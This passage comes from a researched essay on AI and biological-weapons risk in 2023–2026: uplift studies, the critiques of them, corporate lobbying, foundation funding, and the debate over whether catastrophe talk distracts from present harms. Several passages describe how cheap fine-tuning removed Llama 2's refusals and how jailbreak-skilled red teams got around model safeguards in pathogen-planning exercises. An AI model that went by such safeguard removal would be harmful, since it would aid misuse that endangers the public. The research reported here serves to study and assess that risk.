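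In October 2023 some of the same researchers published a second study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). Weights are a model's parameters, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without the developer's supervision. The researchers tested Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released that summer. They gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of the model: Meta's own, and one trained further, at a cost of about $200, to stop it refusing requests. Participants had to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while making their pretended bad intentions obvious.

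Meta's version almost always refused, and the altered version nearly always tried to help. No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The models also invented references and facts, which wasted much of the participants' time.

The comparison between the two versions showed that a few hundred dollars could undo the refusals Meta had built in. It did not measure uplift, because everyone had a model as well as web access, and no group had the web alone. The paper's claim was that future models would be more accurate, and so more dangerous once somebody removed their safeguards. The hackathon provided little evidence for that forecast, which rests on the general rate of progress in AI.

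Gopal and colleagues wanted developers to carry insurance and to be liable for catastrophes that followed from releasing their model weights or letting them leak. A company that sells access to a closed model would have much less to fear from such a law than Meta, so the proposal fits the barriers version of the regulatory-strategy account. It fits the diversion version poorly, because it would create new liability instead of drawing attention away from it. But the researchers were not working for an AI company, and they said that, as makers of open-source software, they regretted their findings.

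Their results also provide a small piece of evidence about Meta, which had few ties to the safety movement but had already trained its model to refuse overt requests for help with a biological weapon. A company can see that answering such a request would cause a scandal without worrying about human extinction.

### Two studies with an internet-only group

RAND produced the first controlled results. Its researchers published a preliminary report in October 2023, before they had scored the experiment. In its newsletter of 17 October, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), RAND said that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed if bad actors used AI to fill the gap. Gopal and colleagues cited the preliminary report and said their own results echoed it.

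The full results followed three months later in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study had 12 teams of three researchers, who played terrorists or other attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two unnamed language models. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. Surviving excerpts of their chats date from August and September 2023. Four biology specialists and four security specialists then rated the written plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

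Plans from the internet-only teams averaged 3.52, and plans from teams with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Neither model made a significant difference by itself, and no plan scored in the range that the researchers labelled satisfactory.

The experiment was small, and Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point. To detect a difference as small as 0.22, they would have needed roughly ten times as many teams. The study would probably have missed a real improvement of half a point, so its result is good evidence only against a large effect. The researchers also thought that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a model.

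Three additional teams illustrate this. Two had the help of a model but little experience of either biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of the 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, received the highest score. But the researchers read its chat logs and attributed the score to careful reading of academic papers. Its first place is also uncertain, because four specialists rated the plan late and without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

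RAND tested two models as companies sold them in mid-2023, with safeguards, and did not test a model without safeguards. One model refused so many questions that its users went back to Google. The other answered more freely, but checking its claims took time.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published on 31 January, describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that answered directly instead of refusing. On a 10-point accuracy scale, average scores were 0.88 points higher for biologists with GPT-4 than for those without it, and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and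 OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift".

The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* reported that the company meant such trials to work as a tripwire that would show when a model had become dangerous, and that it noted information about biological hazards is fairly easy to find online without AI. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, since GPT-4 was its main product, and in showing that it took the danger seriously. A finding of mild, inconclusive uplift suited both interests, but the study was better designed than anything academics without a company's resources had managed until then.

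| Work | When people did it | Published | Group without a model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4 | From August 2022 | March 2023 | None, though testers compared the model with search engines | Faster research, no statistics |
| Anthropic's expert testing | About January to July 2023 | July 2023 | None reported | Effect "likely small today" |
| Soice and colleagues | Spring 2023 | June 2023 | None | No measure of uplift |
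| Gopal and colleagues | Between July and October 2023 | October 2023 | None | No measure of uplift |
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | January 2024 | 4 of 12 main teams | No significant effect |
| OpenAI's trial | By January 2024 | January 2024 | 50 of 100 people | No significant effect |

People overstated the reassuring results too. RAND announced its final report by claiming that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this may go too far, because the teams only wrote plans. Nobody had tested whether a model helps with laboratory work. In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues wrote more cautiously that their results could not disprove the risk.

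### The critique of November 2023

Between the hackathon and the RAND results, a pseudonymous writer posted a long attack on this research on LessWrong, the safety movement's forum. The writer, who favoured open models, had followed every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly.

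The critic argued that evidence that a model is dangerous should show both that it gives people information they can't easily get from the internet or a textbook, and that a lack of this information is what stops people from making weapons. If the real obstacle is equipment, materials or practical skill, a better explanation of the theory changes little.

None of the citations met these standards. Some led to Anthropic's conclusions, which rest on data that nobody outside the company could inspect. Others were speculation that the original sources had heavily caveated. The rest led back to the MIT classroom exercise, which other policy documents had also cited, including an overview by the Center for AI Safety. The critic found the same fault in the hackathon study, which appeared while the post was being written. Almost all the weak papers came from people or organisations that Open Philanthropy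 had funded. The critic suggested that the funder either wanted the truth and failed to notice that its studies had no control groups, or wanted citations to support a ban on open models that it already favoured.

The hackathon researchers accepted part of this criticism. One of them, who posts as a_g, agreed that the paper "doesn't really answer" whether open models of the time were any worse than an internet search, and said the team was uncertain about it. The team admitted that it had not separated claims about current and future models clearly enough, and revised the paper on 1 November. It added that training the altered model on virology papers had not noticeably improved its answers. The critic objected that the revised paper gave no experiment to support that statement, and a_g replied that the team had been able to assess it.

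a_g did not concede on the critic's second standard. In a_g's experience, a newcomer to a biology laboratory mostly needs advice about which procedure to use and what to do when it fails, which a good tutor could supply. A second SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded the work, said they would be excited to see the study repeated with a group that had no model. The employee also pointed out that researchers in this field may hold back their strongest evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. The critic replied that people who want laws based on secret information must be especially careful with the reasoning they make public.

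A co-author of the policy paper also accepted the criticism of the literature it cited and of how strongly it stated its case. Defenders pointed to a footnote in which the authors said they were not calling existing models too risky. The critic conceded that this distinction deserved more attention, but replied that the authors made predictions about some model in the distant future and recommendations for the present.

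Several people objected to the claim about money. Open Philanthropy had also paid for a paper arguing that AI adds little to biological risk and that limiting access to models would not help much. It had funded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford too, where a researcher had made the argument the critic relied on, that developing a weapon is much harder than learning how one works. An employee of another organisation with the same funder said that, with one exception, the funder had never told them what to work on in a year and a half. These examples make the crude form of the "bought footnotes" theory unlikely, but they do not rule out the milder worry that a funder chooses people who already share its concerns and that results confirming those concerns spread further. The critic could find no mention of the sceptical Oxford paper on the movement's forums.

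The movement did circulate RAND's result. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was written to "boost this negative result" by someone who had passed on earlier, more alarming claims in the movement's newsletter. Open Philanthropy had funded Nevo's centre at RAND, though that does not make it responsible for everything RAND publishes. The critic's best argument was that nothing in the chain of citations could have come out in favour of open models. That was true of the studies that existed in November, but the RAND experiment could have gone either way, and its result went against the more alarming claims.

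Whatever their quality, the two academic studies that the critic attacked cannot have caused OpenAI or Anthropic to start testing. OpenAI was recruiting testers ten months before the classroom paper appeared, and Anthropic had nearly finished its work with biologists by the time it did. The studies more likely influenced policy writers, who needed something public to cite while the companies' own evidence was secret.

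### Danger forecast before anyone measured it

By January 2024, OpenAI had tested a model for weapons help and Anthropic had installed filters. Seven companies had made their White House commitments, and President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 had required developers of the most advanced systems to test for biological and nuclear weapons risks. Measured uplift cannot have caused any of these decisions, because the first controlled results came out only that month.

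The capability account therefore has to rest on a forecast about later models, and the forecast was reasonable. Larger models answered biology questions better than smaller ones, developers knew that still larger ones were coming, and safeguards take time to build. OpenAI later wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection was enough.

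But expecting better models does not by itself explain a focus on pandemics. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon, and these killed an average of 0.25 people each. To put pathogens first, a company had to give more weight to a disaster that had never happened than to crimes that happen daily, and to believe that AI could remove an obstacle that had so far stopped attackers. The safety movement already reasoned this way, and the weapons specialists OpenAI had recruited might have too.

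An account based on forecasts is also harder to test, because a reassuring result in 2024 does not count against a danger expected in 2026. RAND could say that attack planning was beyond the models of 2023, but it had not measured how far beyond, so nobody could tell whether the forecast was on schedule. OpenAI kept running uplift tests on its next models after its own trial found little uplift, but that does not reveal its motive. An engineer who expected the next model to be stronger would have kept testing, as would a believer in extinction risk or a company that had promised the White House it would test.

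Some later evidence has supported the forecasters. Anthropic reported in *Strategic warning for AI risk* that novices did somewhat better at planning tasks with a newer model, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could by then guide a motivated user. This makes it more likely that the people who raised the alarm in 2022 and 2023 had good reason to, whether they came from the safety movement or from engineering.

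## 2023: companies ask for regulation

By the spring of 2023 OpenAI had published its weapons-related tests of GPT-4, and Anthropic was partway through its work with biologists. The biosecurity contractor Gryphon Scientific had been helping developers reduce biological misuse since February, according to the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023). Over the next six months company executives raised the weapons risks of AI with lawmakers, and at the end of October President Biden included them in an executive order. Most of the accusations that the companies had an ulterior motive date from the same months.

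### Which dangers each event named

Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked the government to consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities", which he did not define. The document has headings for privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and the economy. Weapons appear once, in a list of subjects on which outside experts had tested GPT-4. Altman also mentioned new tests for capabilities that could destabilize national security, but gave no details.

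Altman was no more alarming in the opening rounds of questions, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. The danger he discussed most concretely was the manipulation of voters.

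An executive who wanted to focus the senators on extinction would have used those openings, so the exchange is evidence against the diversion version of the regulatory-strategy account, at least for that day, and fits the barriers version better. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called licensing the centrepiece of the testimony and judged the proposal unready. Blumenthal praised Altman as "night and day compared to other CEOs". IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

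Senator Richard Durbin asked about liability, recalling that Altman had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 did not cover generative AI. That 1996 law shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. Altman replied that companies like OpenAI bear a lot of responsibility, but that users and the businesses that build on its models do too. He said he did not yet know what the right framework was. Altman neither claimed immunity nor accepted any particular duty, and the bills of 2024 to 2026 are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

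Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They mentioned pandemics as a danger of comparable size and did not say that AI might cause one.

Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary, unenforceable commitments at the White House on 21 July. They promised to test whether their models could help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, hack, or copy themselves, and to test them for bias and discrimination.

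Four days later, Amodei argued to the same Senate subcommittee that biological risks should come first. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by when he expected them. Bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation were already problems. Large-scale misuse of science, above all biology, would come within two to three years. Loss of control over autonomous systems, which at the extreme could mean extinction, was further off. He wanted the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks because Anthropic's study had found that models could fill in some of the hard steps in making a biological weapon, though "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend suggested a substantial risk that they would soon fill in all of them.

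Amodei wrote in his testimony that long-term risks are too abstract for policymakers, and that it may be best to approach them indirectly, through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". This is the clearest statement from 2023 linking the fear of extinction, which his company's founders shared with the safety movement, to the biological risks the company described to lawmakers. It also shows that he chose his emphasis partly with his audience in mind, which fits the strategic account. But he adopted this strategy because of a belief about extinction, and he was open about it.

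He also asked for more than most companies would like. His proposal would have required every new model to pass safety tests before release. He warned that this might slow AI development substantially and that the slowdown "may be a necessary outcome". The slowdown would have affected Anthropic too, though a smaller rival would have found the tests harder to pay for. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm about biological attacks.

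Biden signed his executive order on 30 October. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a very large model, how they protected its weights, and what their safety tests had found. The threshold was 10^26 computing operations, more than any publicly known model had then used. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

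| Date in 2023 | Event | Hazards named | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Altman's written testimony | Privacy, children's safety, inaccuracy, disinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs; weapons in passing | A request for licences |
| 30 May | Extinction statement | Human extinction | None |
| 21 July | White House commitments | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, self-copying models, bias, privacy | Voluntary |
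| 25 July | Amodei's written testimony | Biology first, then cyber, chemical and nuclear misuse; loss of control; present harms | A request for compulsory tests |
| 30 October | Executive order | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control; also discrimination, privacy, jobs | Compulsory reports for the largest models |

If OpenAI was seeking a barrier against smaller competitors in May, the order did not provide one. It created no licences, and its reporting threshold exempted every newcomer as well as OpenAI's own existing models.

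### The accusers and what they had at stake

In June Marc Andreessen called executives who wanted licences "bootleggers", meaning people who support regulation because they profit from it. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's deep-learning team who now invests in AI start-ups, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large companies were feeding fears of extinction to win rules that would damage open-source competitors. At almost the same time Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture. He argued that if they succeeded, a handful of companies would control AI. Hassabis publicly disagreed.

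All three men had something to lose. LeCun's employer, Meta, was giving away the weights of its Llama models, and Andreessen and Ng had money in start-ups that a licensing agency might have shut out. Wei and colleagues list LeCun and Clément Delangue, the head of the open-model company Hugging Face, among the accusers whose charges seem to serve their own interests. Their self-interest is a reason to check the accusation, but not to dismiss it, since people facing a barrier to entry are often the first to notice it.

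Altman's later conduct gives the accusers some support. Fortune (2025) reported that when he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he stressed that ill-considered regulation must not slow American AI down. This fits the barriers version, which predicts that a company will lose interest in licences once a licensing law is unlikely to pass. But it also fits the simpler explanation that Altman was adjusting to a Congress that now cared mostly about beating China.

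The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York that studies the social effects of AI, did not sell models. Its researchers argued that talk of distant dangers lets companies delay taking responsibility for systems already in use. In April 2023 they urged the European Union to keep general-purpose models inside its AI Act and hold the developers responsible. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as "high risk", such as software that screens job applicants.

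The fullest recent statement of the diversion argument is Kayser-Bril (2026), *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, from AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decision-making. It starts with the tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives found a new trick, drawing attention to potential future harms and away from documented ones. He points out that even the nuclear industry always minimised its catastrophes.

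Kayser-Bril's account of 2023 begins in March, when Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. In May the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated its wording in a speech and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had accepted. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. Kayser-Bril says that earlier official documents, such as a 2016 American report and a 2021 Commission paper, had never listed the collapse of society among the risks of AI.

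Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this in a secret meeting, and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story worked and kept telling it. His explanation is more plausible than a secret plan, but it is hard to check, because an executive who believed the story would also have kept telling it. The tobacco comparison rests on internal decisions that became public, and the essay has no equivalent from an AI company. The closest equivalent is a set of documents from Brussels.

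### OpenAI in Brussels

*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI worked to soften the AI Act while Altman toured world capitals calling for regulation. The article is based on records that Time obtained from the European Commission through freedom-of-information requests and published in June 2023.

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022, worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. In September the company followed up with a seven-page white paper, arguing that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI listed its own precautions, called its approach "industry-leading", and asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work.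 It also wanted exceptions in employment and education, so that drafting a job description or an exam question would not count as high-risk.

OpenAI got much of what it asked for. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and the language treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It instead set a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products run. Their developers had to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose the use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told Time that it had supported the new category and had commented on the earlier draft because European policymakers asked it to.

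Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights group Access Now, said OpenAI boasted about its precautions but refused when anyone proposed making them the legal minimum. That is a fair description of the white paper, which is the best evidence from 2023 for the regulatory-strategy account. The duties OpenAI resisted concerned present harms, such as deception and unfair treatment at school or work.

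The dates and arguments fit the diversion story less well. OpenAI made its case in Brussels in 2022, months before ChatGPT and before either open letter. It also played down the danger. At a later meeting, on 31 March 2023, an employee assured officials that the company could adjust its models to refuse questions about making dangerous substances.

The white paper raises a problem for the safety-influence account too. OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, a month before it sent the paper. If fear of future models had been its overriding motive, OpenAI might have warned European officials that its existing products were a poor guide to its next ones. But the passages Perrigo reports are about GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2.

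Altman has a partial answer to the charge of hypocrisy. He asked the Senate to require licences for models above a capability threshold, while OpenAI asked Brussels for light treatment of models it thought were below any such threshold, and a person could honestly want both. He was also open about his dislike of the European law. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that he had many criticisms of it and that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, a threat he soon withdrew. But the position also suited OpenAI, since it meant strict rules for future models and lenient ones for products the company was already selling.

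### Who signed the letters and who lobbied

Kayser-Bril treats "Big AI" as one actor. The letters had different signatories, however, and the companies that lobbied over the Act gave different reasons.

| Company or person | March 2023 call for a pause | May 2023 extinction statement | Reported lobbying on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Signed | Did not sign | None |
| OpenAI | Altman did not sign | Altman signed | General-purpose systems are not high-risk by themselves |
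| Google | Hassabis did not sign | Hassabis signed | Duties belong to the companies that apply a model to risky uses |
| Microsoft | No top executive signed | Its chief technology officer signed | Same argument as Google |
| Anthropic | Amodei did not sign | Amodei signed | None |
| Mistral | Founded after the letter | No founder signed | Sought an exemption |

The March letter is weak evidence about the frontier developers. The Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, organised it, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. The pause would have applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would have hurt OpenAI most. Kayser-Bril says Musk had earlier promoted a futuristic transport scheme to stop a Californian railway. This may well be relevant to Musk, who announced his own AI company that July, but it has little bearing on Altman or Amodei.

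The May statement is more relevant because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did sign it. Kayser-Bril describes it as a letter from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, without mentioning the non-profit that wrote it or academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who signed both letters and had no AI product to protect.

None of the reported lobbying on the Act relied on extinction. Google and Microsoft wanted to move duties onto their customers. Mistral, a French start-up, sought an exemption with the help of Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister. Two European experts told Wei and colleagues that lobbyists were appealing to national interests on behalf of local companies. Any industry might make these arguments. The evidence supports Kayser-Bril's claim that executives who spoke of extinction worked for companies seeking lighter duties for existing products. Nothing in the records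 Time obtained supports the further claim that talk of extinction won them those lighter duties, and OpenAI had made its main requests eight months before the statement appeared. Whether the talk drew legislators' time away from present harms is a separate question that needs evidence from legislatures.

### Open Philanthropy's money in Washington

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* identified a different set of people with influence, tracing money from Open Philanthropy to people working on AI policy across the government.

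The most direct channel was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that pays the salaries of technology fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for its first group. By October 2023, Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity with the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation. Another Horizon fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Blumenthal, who was then proposing an AI licensing regime with Senator Josh Hawley.

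Larger sums went to think tanks. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million in late 2022, a few months before it published the extinction statement. The same funder had therefore supported the organisation behind the statement, much of the research on AI and pandemics, and some of the staff who briefed senators on both subjects.

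Politico also found that on 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist whom the article calls a well-known effective altruist, emailed several policy groups a detailed plan for licensing AI developers. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and he asked the groups to keep it off the public internet. He sent the email four weeks before Altman proposed licences to the Senate. It shows that people in the safety movement were promoting licences on Capitol Hill without prompting from OpenAI, though not that Altman took the idea from RAND.

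Most of the people named replied. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or send fellows to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document is in slight tension with his statement, because it said the programme would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though they need not hold any particular worldview. Blumenthal's office said he makes his own decisions. RAND's spokesman said that Alstott's plan was private because it was unfinished, and that strict rules prevent funders from influencing the institution's analysis. Dustin Moskovitz promised that any returns on his Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy.

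Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences would favour the few companies able to meet the requirements. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules for the most advanced models would help smaller companies by putting costs only on those with vast resources. Which of them is right depends on where the threshold for the rules is set and whether it changes. A start-up training small models would stay below a high threshold, but one trying to catch OpenAI would eventually reach it and have to comply with less money than OpenAI has.

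Anthropic's position is some evidence against the suspicion that the movement wanted licences to benefit its own companies. Anthropic had the closest ties to Open Philanthropy of any developer, yet its co-founder Jack Clark tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". But Clark's position was close to Amodei's, since a test that a model must pass before release works much like a licence.

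In a second article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Politico reported that RAND had played "a crucial role" in drafting the October executive order, after taking more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. If so, the safety movement helped shape the first compulsory American rules on the subject, which required companies to report on exactly the hazards that worried the movement and the weapons specialists. This is a stronger link between the movement and company practice than a shared house or an investment, but it runs through the government and came late. OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested whether their models could help with weapons, so the order could only have given them another reason to continue.

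RAND's role has other possible explanations. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in the Biden White House, and RAND has advised the government on weapons since the 1940s. In March 2023, before either of that year's grants, Matheny raised concerns about AI and biology in Senate testimony that Amodei cited in July. In September Matheny became a trustee of the body that Anthropic set up to oversee its mission. An official looking for an expert on AI and pathogens in 2023 would probably have found Matheny without a foundation's help.

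Other biologists complained that Open Philanthropy's money had distorted research. Nancy Connell of Rutgers University said that while she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors pressed researchers to present issues as catastrophic to secure future Open Philanthropy grants. The center replied that its work on large biological threats long predated the first grant. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, said people had also called its pandemic work speculative before COVID.

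Politico reported that both supporters and critics attributed this network's growth largely to Washington's shortage of staff with technical expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise generally turn to dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. In 2023 they could also turn to a foundation whose main donor had invested in one of those companies. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, credited it with starting to build a policy network nearly ten years earlier, when few others cared. That early start is hard to explain as a response to lawsuits or the AI Act.

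### Seventeen interviews

To get beyond individual accusations, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked experts how companies were influencing AI policy. In January and February 2024, Wei interviewed 17 people, mostly in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. He did not contact anyone who worked at a company that builds general-purpose models.

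In 15 of the interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss. Lobbying and similar advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, but most did not think companies had already captured American policy.

The figure of 15 supports the diversion version less than it first seems to, because most of the examples do not involve catastrophe. Experts described companies warning that regulation would mean losing the race with China, presenting safety as opposed to innovation, offering their own voluntary standards as a model for law, and steering debates into engineering details that officials could not follow. In one example, the distraction was itself a present harm. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies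 treated the diversity of people in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of ethics, which drew attention away from surveillance, labour and inequality.

The interviews give less support to the idea that companies wanted regulation to create barriers to entry. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers were not trying to keep competitors out through regulation because their products were not yet profitable. An economist said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, since that cost already keeps competitors out. A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they face no new expense while their competitors have to catch up.

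Wei and colleagues caution that they did not choose their interviewees at random. Wei was a fellow at RAND, gifts from RAND's supporters funded the work, and Politico's coverage had already made RAND part of the debate. A researcher there might be slower to notice influence from foundations than from companies. The study set out to examine only companies, so it cannot compare the influence of corporate lobbying with that of Open Philanthropy's grants. The interviewees did include critics of both the industry and the technology, and one of them said large companies back rules for political advantage when a competitor is behaving unpopularly.

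Drawing on press reports, Wei and colleagues also note that many companies publicly supported regulation but were much less supportive in private. OpenAI's white paper is a documented case.

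## 2023 to 2026: did talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

One version of the regulatory-strategy account holds that companies raised catastrophic risks to divert attention from present harms. It depends on attention being scarce. If senators can hold hearings on both engineered viruses and biased hiring software, a company gains little by bringing up the viruses. Attention could be scarce among the public, lawmakers or companies, and each case needs its own evidence. The public may worry less about discrimination or lost jobs after reading about extinction. Lawmakers may spend their few hearings and staff on pathogens. Companies may move money and people from one kind of safety work to another.

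### Critics and executives make the same argument

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The editors of *Nature* had made a similar complaint that June. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

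Before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that worrying so much about distant dangers means "you spend less time worrying about stuff right here in front of you". DailyAI reported that he wanted the summit to concentrate on the threat generative AI posed to elections. Hogg (2023) reported in Fortune that Clegg also called public fears of AI a "moral panic" and warned against regulating too early. In the summer of 2023, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, had also called debates about extinction a distraction.

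Clegg should have welcomed talk of catastrophe if it protected AI companies from scrutiny, because critics had long blamed Meta's social networks for spreading false political claims. But rules against catastrophic misuse could have made it harder for Meta to keep giving away its models' weights. His position suggests that each company preferred to discuss whichever danger would hurt its business least. That fits the barriers version, in which market leaders raise the alarm and challengers object, better than it fits an industry-wide diversion.

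### What people worried about after reading the headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

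Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Later studies also asked how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Reading about extinction raised the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. It did not lower the rating for immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

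One result did point toward distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but after the correction this fell just short of significance (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study, which was larger, asked the question again and found a difference of 0.11 in the opposite direction, small enough to be due to chance. The data therefore show no consistent sign of distraction, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

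Participants in the experiment could also rate every danger as serious, whereas an editor with one front page or a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose. Participants read five headlines once, after a year in which the control group had probably seen plenty of similar ones, so the experiment could have missed a slow effect. A survey of the public also cannot show how lawmakers set agendas or how companies set budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the questions of funding, agenda-setting and regulators' attention.

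Extinction was also a small part of news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to label the risks in a large collection of news coverage, and existential risks made up about 3.5% of the labels. A count of labels doesn't show how prominently each risk was covered, but it makes it unlikely that extinction filled the news.

### Searches, followers and grants after the spring of 2023

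In late 2023 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, tried to measure whether the surge of interest in extinction risk that spring had drawn attention away from other concerns. The writer worked in AI governance and said they were closer to people who worry about existential risk than to those who focus on present harms. They looked at new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of prominent critics, grants to organisations that work on present harms, and the history of environmentalism.

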